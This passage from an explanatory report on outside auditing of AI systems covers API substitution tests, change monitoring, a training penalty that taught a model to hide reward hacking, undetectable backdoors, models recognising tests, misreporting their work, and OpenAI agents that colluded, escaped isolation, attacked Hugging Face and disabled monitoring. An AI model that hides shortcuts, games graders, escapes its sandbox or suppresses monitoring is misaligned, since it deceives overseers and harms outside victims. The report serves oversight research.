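where P describes the reference copy and Q the API. Gao and colleagues measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Their test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages:

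MMD = (similarity among reference answers) + (similarity among API answers) − 2 × (similarity between reference and API answers).

If one model wrote everything, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is close to zero. Suppose that reference answers match each other at 12 positions on average and API answers match each other at 14, but a reference answer and an API answer match at only 10. The statistic is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. The study rescales the counts, but the logic is the same. To find out whether 6 is unusual, the tester draws both sets of answers from the reference copy, calculates the statistic, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats that give at least 6.

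Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They quantized some, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarked others, which biases the wording so that people can later recognize the text. They gave each model being compared 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and collected 10 answers per snippet, for 250 answers per model. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real alteration, was 77.4%. It was much weaker against the mildest alteration, which stores the weights at half precision.

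The test also detected fine-tuning (further training) on just 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from an encyclopedia. This matters for safeguards because it shows that training for one purpose can change a model's behavior elsewhere. The test was better at detecting when the model had been replaced with a different one. It caught every swap except some within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

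### The audit of 31 endpoints

Gao and colleagues accepted both the full-precision and half-precision versions of a model as faithful, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. They set the false alarm rate at 1%, repeated each test ten times and failed an endpoint if at least half the repeats found a difference. They tested every endpoint on the Wikipedia task, and also tested most endpoints serving the two smaller models on coding and general chat prompts. Each audit cost at most $1.

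| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

With a 1% false alarm rate, fewer than one of the 31 endpoints should fail by chance, so most of these differences are real. But a provider can cause a difference without swapping the model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, and they also varied less than the original's. Using the right weights with a different randomness setting could produce both results.

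Passing doesn't prove that an endpoint is faithful either. Together passed every test, though it was one of only two providers that disclosed changes of this kind, in its case quantization. The study discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

The result also depended on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia snippets but failed on coding and chat. None of the three sets of prompts was designed to trigger safeguards, so a provider could have removed a filter for weapons questions and still passed. Testing whether a safeguard has changed requires prompts that should trigger it.

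### Providers that substitute only some answers

The 2024 test is much weaker if a provider sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If a share *s* of the answers come from the substitute, the expected statistic shrinks with the square of *s*:

MMD for partial substitution = s² × MMD for full substitution.

When a substituted model writes 20% of the answers, the difference the test measures is only 4% of its full size. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test did no better than chance when a quantized model wrote 20% of the answers. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the quantized version wrote every answer. The median power of 77% that Gao and colleagues reported may therefore not hold for a new model or a different alteration.

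Cai and colleagues also tried simpler methods. Software trained to recognize models by their style was right about half the time when telling quantized versions from the originals, no better than guessing. A model asked to identify itself usually gives only its family and developer, and one line in the system prompt can make it give a false name.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The tester collects many answers to each prompt from the reference copy, then ranks all the answers, including the API's, by how predictable their wording is under the reference copy. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so clustering across prompts, for example near the unpredictable end, indicates that the models differ. With the same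 number of API requests, this test was more powerful than the 2024 test in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried, including one in which a hidden system prompt jailbroke the model.

Honest providers use different software, randomness settings and default instructions, and Cai and colleagues warn that these differences can make an endpoint fail a test even when it serves the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes such differences from partial substitution by looking for outliers. A different setting shifts all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most of them unchanged and adds a few that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The method detected low rates of substitution with few requests while keeping false alarms under control.

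### Why closed models are harder to check

All these tests need a trusted reference copy of the model. For Llama, a tester can download Meta's weights and run them. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that with their closed models.

If a reseller offers access to a closed model, researchers can use the developer's own API as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses this approach to check resellers of 16 models, including Claude and GPT models, and estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts. Because it relies on the developer's API, it can't show whether the developer itself serves what it claims. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) doesn't need a reference copy, but it tests only whether an API applies the level of reasoning effort that the customer selected.

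Cai and colleagues suggest using a feature of some recent chips, a sealed area that can certify which code and weights are running inside it. In a trial on one Nvidia chip, using the sealed area reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. A developer could use the certification to prove that customers get the same model that outside evaluators examined, without showing anyone the weights. This would require the developer's agreement and everyone else's trust in the chip maker.

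Without that cooperation, outsiders can still check whether a closed model has changed by using Gao and colleagues' method with the API's old answers as the reference. This comparison can't show what the model was originally, so it would not detect a cheaper model that the company had served since the first day.

### Monitoring endpoints for changes

Regular monitoring has to be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply and the probabilities the model gave its top candidates for that token. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared the averages for adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only large, unusual jumps. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year,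 compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they observed those endpoints for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though Nebius, one of the two that replied, said it makes changes regularly.

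Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that needs only text. It uses prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied to be the model's first word. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but at a tie it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one word appears.

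To find prompts that a model was about equally likely to answer with either of two words, the researchers sent short random inputs three times each and kept those that produced different replies. They then sent five of these prompts three times each, every day. If both words are still equally likely, the three replies to one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts on only about one day in 1,000. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

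Neither method is likely to detect a new safety filter, because a single letter should not trigger a filter for harmful requests. A tester could use cheap monitoring to decide when to repeat a safeguard test early, but should also repeat the test on a fixed schedule.

### A worked example

Suppose that a tester sends a closed model 200 harmful requests in week one and 200 more of the same type in week five. The model refuses 190 the first time (95%) and 176 the second (88%). Over both weeks together, it refuses 366 of 400, or 91.5%. The two-proportion statistic divides the difference between the weeks by the typical size of a chance difference:

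z = (0.95 − 0.88) ÷ √(0.915 × 0.085 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.5.

If the refusal rate hadn't changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The tester has good evidence that the system's behavior changed, but only a rough idea of how much, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 1.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

This calculation assumes the 400 results are independent. If each week's requests are 20 ideas in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings of an idea alike, the tester has only 20 independent results a week. The statistic then falls to about 0.8 and the p-value rises to about 0.4, which is no evidence of a change.

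If the tester instead sends the same 200 requests both times, comparing the two responses to each request is better. Suppose 14 requests went from refused to answered and none went the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the chance of such a one-sided result would be about 1 in 8,000.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Someone who runs the comparison every week for a year and treats any p below 0.01 as an alarm has about a 41% chance of at least one alarm even if nothing changes. A tester who sees an alarm should therefore check it with a fresh set of answers before reporting it.

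Even a confirmed drop doesn't show what changed. The company may have updated the model, loosened a filter, edited the system prompt or started sending some requests to another model. Chauvin and colleagues cite examples from 2025. Modified system prompts reached users of Grok on X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

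If the tester uses a language model to grade the answers, an update to that grader can also look like a change in the system under test. The tester can check for this by regrading the week-one answers with the current grader. Where the API labels classifier blocks, as Fable 5's does, the tester can count those blocks separately from the model's own refusals and get some idea of whether the classifier or the model changed.

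### Apps, APIs and special versions

Two people using a model with the same name on the same day can get different systems. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes system prompts that add instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai. The site also displays a banner that directs users with voting questions to a nonpartisan resource. A tester who asked the same questions through the API could miss both safeguards.

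The same issue led to a dispute in 2024, after the news organization Proof News tested models' answers to election questions through their APIs. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* acknowledged that the chatbots might perform differently. A Meta spokesperson said that using APIs made the analysis "meaningless", because the public wouldn't use Llama 2, a model for developers, to ask about elections. Proof News replied that voters may use these models unknowingly, through apps that other companies build on the APIs. The results are therefore meaningful for those apps, but not for Meta's own chatbot.

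Later that year, in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Proof News put some of the same questions to the chatbots. Asked where to vote in one zip code, ChatGPT gave a government website and a valid phone number. In January, the API version had pointed to an unofficial site. The app and the API might answer differently, but OpenAI could also have improved the model in the meantime, or fixed those particular answers, because Proof News had sent the companies the questions their models got wrong. To isolate the effect of the app, a tester would have to send new questions through both the app and the API on the same day.

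AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, concluded from its election tests that API access alone doesn't allow fully realistic investigations. It wants companies to give researchers broader access.

Special versions for selected customers can be hard to tell apart from the public ones. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, so they would probably respond alike to harmless prompts that come nowhere near triggering a filter. But researchers who test Fable 5's safeguards learn little about what a customer can obtain from the less guarded Mythos 5.

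In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It ranked near the top, but the different version that Meta released for download ranked far lower when LMArena added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but someone who saw only the leaderboard would have credited the score to the downloadable model. Because Llama 4 has open weights, outsiders could run the released version themselves and compare the answers, which they couldn't have done with a closed model.

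### Whether a company could treat testers differently

Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could pass an audit by comparing incoming prompts with known test questions, then sending any matches to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. Cai, Zhu and their colleagues present this as a threat to plan for and do not report catching a provider doing it.

An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" would be especially easy for a provider to recognize. Chauvin and colleagues argue that treating such requests differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would harm a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The reputational risk is a reasonable deterrent for large companies, but a weaker one for a reseller with little reputation to lose.

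Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Safeguard testers can't do this as easily, because a request for help with a weapon stands out whoever sends it. That isn't a flaw in the test if the company blocks the same request from everyone. The result is misleading only if the company recognizes the particular tester or a published set of questions, so testers need fresh wording and accounts that the company can't link to them. (A model may also recognize a test by itself, without any decision by the company.)

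An experiment could directly check whether a known research account gets special treatment. The tester would write 400 new requests, randomly assign half to the known account and half to unlinked accounts, and send both halves over the same period. The two-proportion test from the worked example could then compare the refusal rates. If the true rates were 95% for the known account and 88% for the others, the test would have about a 71% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold.

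A gap could still have an innocent explanation, since a company may reasonably be stricter with an account that has sent harmful requests for months. To rule this out, researchers would need to give the unlinked accounts a similar history, which takes time and makes the company more likely to suspend them before the experiment begins.

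## Google's mistaken training penalty: what outputs do not reveal about training

Repeated testing can show that a model's behavior has changed, but it rarely shows what the developer did to change it. In October 2026, Google disclosed a training error whose effects an outsider could easily have mistaken for an improvement. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. By the end of training, the model wrote about shortcuts much less often but showed more signs of taking them.

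Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The error did not affect Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), says the figures come from "an existing small training run, not part of any production model".

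### How the penalty backfired

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that recognizes the grader's test cases and returns the expected answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and often mention such shortcuts in that reasoning. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch bad behavior.

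If the grader also sees the reasoning and deducts points for shortcuts, the model's score can rise in two ways. The model can stop taking shortcuts, or it can stop mentioning them. Suppose that a shortcut earns 1 point, that the penalty is half a point, and that the grader notices 90% of the shortcuts the model mentions but only 30% of the others. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time. The average scores are then:

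- Shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55
- Honest attempt: 0.60
- Shortcut, not mentioned: 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85

With these invented numbers, the penalty makes honesty pay better than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut pays best of all. Google's figures fit this pattern:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Frequency of shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
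| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first one. The size of the effect is less certain, because the two runs could have differed by chance and the effect might be different in a large production run.

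The 61% figure counts words, not shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, judging by its solutions, 126 at the end. Shortcuts it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it discussed openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or 10%. The 61% and 10% figures can both be right, since a model can mention a shortcut more briefly, and can also use the same words when it considers a shortcut and rejects it. Neither measure of the reasoning would have shown that shortcuts had become more common.

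### What an outsider would have seen

Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. An outsider who could search the full reasoning for signs of cheating would have found far fewer after this training than before it, and would naturally have concluded that the model had become more honest.

A more careful tester could instead have chosen tasks on which shortcuts are easy to recognize, counted the shortcuts in the solutions, and checked what share of them the reasoning mentions. About 44 independent shortcuts from each version of the model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 11.2% to 36.4% at the usual 5% significance threshold. But the tester would need both versions, and companies don't normally offer customers a copy from early in training.

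Even then, the tester would know only that silent shortcuts had become more common. Tracing this increase to the penalty took records of what the grader received and how it calculated the score, saved solutions and reasoning from different stages of training, and the comparison run. Seeing these records requires outside-the-box access. The public knows about the error because Google chose to publish it. Anthropic similarly disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of Claude Mythos Preview.

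### Different training, similar outputs

A model that takes shortcuts without mentioning them could have learned to do so in several ways. Its developer might have penalized its reasoning, deliberately or by accident. Penalizing only its final answers might have had a similar effect, since the same network writes both the answers and the reasoning. The developer might also have penalized an older model's reasoning, then trained the new model on text the older one wrote. In that case, the promise "we do not penalize this model's written reasoning" would be literally true but misleading.

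*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an experiment in which researchers trained open models on tasks the models could cheat on. When the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behavior, the models learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were solving the problem. A KL penalty is a common part of training and isn't aimed at the reasoning in particular, so an outsider who saw only the models' outputs could easily have blamed the wrong cause.

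Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence is worth:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(outputs | penalty) ÷ P(outputs | no penalty).

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a company penalized its model's reasoning, and then finds that the model rarely mentions its shortcuts. If 90% of penalized models and 60% of other models behave this way, the tester's estimate should rise only to about 27%. If penalized and other models behaved this way equally often, the estimate should not change, however many answers the tester collected.

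More unusual behavior can give a stronger hint about how a model was trained. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Pressure on the reasoning during training could explain this ability, but so could general training in following instructions. A tester can use a result like this to decide what to ask the company, but not to establish how it trained the model.

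### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Google's error was accidental and changed the model's behavior often enough to measure. A dishonest developer could hide a change much better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient black-box tester can detect. The backdoor is a secret way to change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a system for approving loans. The company could then tell applicants, for a fee, what tiny change to the requested amount would guarantee approval.

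The proof uses digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update comes from its real maker. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not create a new one. The dishonest trainer proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier *h*, which answers either +1 or −1.
2. Add a routine that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
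3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, return the answer from *h*.
4. If the signature is valid, return the opposite answer.

To detect the backdoor from outside, a tester has to find an input that the altered classifier and *h* classify differently, which amounts to forging a signature without the secret key.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. "Efficient" excludes testers with enough computing power to try every possible signature. If only one candidate in 2¹²⁸ were valid, a tester who guessed a billion times a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it. Ordinary sampling can show that a classifier rarely misbehaves, but the person with the key can still trigger the bad answer every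 time.

The theorem covers any method of training a classifier. A filter that either allows or blocks a request is a classifier, so a dishonest supplier could in principle sell a safety filter with a hidden way through it. The proof does not directly cover a chatbot that writes long answers. It shows that good test results cannot rule out such a backdoor, but it is not evidence that any company has planted one.

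Looking inside the system helps in some cases. The signature method does not hide the checking routine from someone who can read the classifier's weights, though that person still couldn't find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that an efficient tester cannot detect, even with the weights and training data. Their proof covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features, and it relies on further cryptographic assumptions. It does not cover the large networks behind current chatbots.

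No secret key protects an error like Google's, so the theorem gives no reason to think that testers can't find its effects, but they would have difficulty working out the cause.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, also limits what outputs reveal. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

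The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. A model can consider the possibility and then act as it would have anyway. The figure would also mean less if the model had the same suspicion during most of its ordinary work. What matters for a safeguard test is the difference

P(bad behavior | model thinks the task is real) − P(bad behavior | model suspects a test).

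If this difference is large, a model could do well in every test and still misbehave in use. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Anthropic's researchers struggled with this problem in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because they could not easily tell whether it was behaving well only because it suspected it was being tested.

Outsiders can measure part of the difference by telling a model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), testers gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When they added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as tentative, and the model may also have taken the added line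 to mean that its user would disapprove of shortcuts. The effect of suspecting a test could be larger than these figures suggest, because the model may have suspected one even without the added line.

The same testers first thought their automated graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, because its descriptions of its work sounded honest. Then they compared the descriptions with the code and found the model had misreported some of the numbers it used. The model rarely cheated on most of their test tasks, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task they ran for comparison. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. That would be progress if it also holds when the models don't suspect a test.

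*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a white-box measurement in which Anthropic used Mythos 5.2's internal activations to judge whether the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. So even evidence from inside the model does not yet show testers how its behavior differs when it thinks it is being tested.

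Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give evaluators deeper than black-box access. It cites the European Union's code of practice, which requires evaluators to minimize the risk of deception by the model, including deliberate underperformance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also studied whether the models could distinguish such tests from real use. A finding of no sabotage is more convincing when the model is poor at making that distinction.

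### What outputs do reveal about training

Outputs can sometimes reveal facts about training. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, and the tester has ruled out a web search or the prompt as the source, the passage or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training data. A publisher could make the test stricter by hiding a random 12-digit number in an article, since a model that had never seen the number would have one chance in a trillion of guessing it.

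An outsider can refute a developer's claim that it never trained on an archive by getting the model to repeat an article from it. Failing to get the article doesn't confirm the claim, because the model may have trained on it without memorizing it, or a filter may block the text. A training penalty on written reasoning is harder to expose because it leaves no passage or number for the model to repeat.

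Researchers can also look for goals that a developer has deliberately planted in a model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening. But in a personal note on related work, Taylor writes that researchers can currently usually find hidden goals if the model is aware of having them. Some of the methods are white-box, and Taylor warns that the task may get much harder as models become more capable. Google's penalty also differs from a planted goal because a model can stop mentioning shortcuts without knowing why, so asking it may not help.

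One can also reasonably argue that results matter more than process. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will give instructions for ransomware can ask it for them, and has little need to know how the company trained it to refuse. An odd training history might not matter if the results are good, and even a perfect one would not excuse bad results.

The Google case partly supports this argument. The most direct evidence of trouble was the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts in the solutions. A tester who measured that rise would have learned more than one who accepted a promise about training. The KL penalty experiment also shows that a company could keep its promise not to penalize reasoning and still end up with a model that hides its shortcuts.

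But the penalty also damaged a tool the company uses to check results. Suppose a monitor reads only the reasoning and catches every shortcut the model mentions. In the earlier illustration, it would miss 11 of 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 46 of 126 at the end, while raising fewer alarms. Developers rely on such monitors most when they can't easily check the work itself, for example in tasks with thousands of steps. Good results on short tests would not show that the monitor had become less reliable on such tasks.

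Knowledge of the training process is also useful because a model that suspects it is being tested can produce misleading results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses evidence about both training and behavior. As one step in its safety argument, the report argues that the company's specific training processes were somewhat unlikely to have caused severe hidden problems. It lists evaluation awareness among the argument's limitations. Outsiders can test some of the behavioral claims in such an argument, but they mostly have to trust the company about the training.

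### Why promises about training are hard to check

A single answer can disprove a claim about a model's behavior, but a promise never to penalize written reasoning covers every stage of training, including stages that left no visible effect. To confirm that a company kept the promise, an auditor would have to check what each grader could see, how it calculated rewards, and whether the company's records cover all the training that went into the released model. Sincere assurances from staff are not enough, because a company can break the promise without knowing it, as Google's accident shows.

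Cryptography might eventually replace some of this trust. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a developer could prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because one of the backdoors they describe requires tampering only with those. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. These methods also work best when the customer specifies the procedure and the developer only supplies the computing power, but AI companies design their own training and keep much of it secret.

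In the meantime, a company could add a promise easier to test. It could commit to keeping the share of shortcuts that the model's reasoning doesn't mention below a stated level on a stated type of task, and let outside researchers read the full reasoning for those tasks. The researchers would choose new tasks, check the solutions for shortcuts and count how many the reasoning left out. They still couldn't certify how the company trained the model, but they could detect the kind of damage that Google found, whatever its cause.

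## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: internal and unreleased models

Outsiders can at least query a released model and look for traces of how its developer trained it. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold, so nobody outside the company could have tested it beforehand.

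### The attack and its apparent motive

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company intended each agent to work alone in an environment without internet access.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many wrote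 in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

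Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a grader would check their records and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check, so the agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

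OpenAI describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to steal solutions. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because agents that could already produce the answers had little use for stolen solutions. But that explanation relies on the agents' written reasoning, which can be incomplete, and some agents did hope to find solutions to their own tasks.

### How the company and the public found out

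OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents start leaving each other messages; an OpenAI team notices some of this and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
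| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to connect its agents with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

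Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the platform reported the intrusion to law enforcement. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own network, there would have been no outside victim to report the attack.

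The July 19 alert concerned a separate series of events, in which agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research computing systems. In another evaluation the same day, agents running on a different internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of a service OpenAI had already rebuilt. This potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. In a later account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI says that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

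The second model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release, but its later training differed. METR's investigation did not cover the July 19 events, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

### Which models and safeguards were in use

METR attributes about 95% of the activity to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it.

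OpenAI's July announcement, quoted in ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, called this model a "pre-release model", but its August technical report says that the company never intended to release it. Outsiders may therefore never get to test this research prototype, as they eventually could with some form of a pre-release model. METR did not examine whether the prototype could have influenced later products, for example by generating their training data.

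OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers for the evaluation. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's full abilities, but safety then depends on the isolation of the test environment and on staff noticing when something goes wrong, and both failed in July.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have caught the behavior. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with a commercial product's instructions and software. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. METR thought the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this. OpenAI chose the experiments after it knew what to look for, and it has not published enough detail for others to repeat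 them.

### Why tests of the public product could not have shown this

If OpenAI's figures are right, they also show that testing the product could have revealed little. Suppose that agents without the product's safeguards try to break into outside systems in 5% of long runs. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. If the safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, to 0.05%, the tester would need about 6,000.

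Even 6,000 runs might miss the behavior, because the conditions inside OpenAI were unusual in other ways. The company gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. Thousands of agents also shared a service that let them find one another. Someone testing a single agent through the API would not have reproduced the cooperation that made the attack possible.

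A determined outsider could build a similar environment and run copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in it. The hacking tasks would probably trigger the product's classifiers, and OpenAI might suspend the account. The test would also cover only the model that was responsible for just 5% of the activity.

FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month that the model, running inside OpenAI, helped hack Hugging Face. These findings are compatible because FAR.AI tested whether a customer could get harmful help past the safeguards, whereas the agents in OpenAI's evaluation ran without classifiers and no user had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

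### Three blind spots

Models used only inside a company are the most obvious gap in outside testing. A developer may use such a model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor for months before releasing anything. The risks also differ from a chatbot's because an internal agent may have access to the systems meant to supervise it, and outside researchers can't test what it would do with that access through a public chatbot. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

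A released model can also run inside the company with its safeguards reduced, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic also said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during its own testing, while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. A black-box test through Claude's API would have examined the same kind of model with more protection around it, so a good result would have been evidence about the product but not about how safely Anthropic conducts its research.

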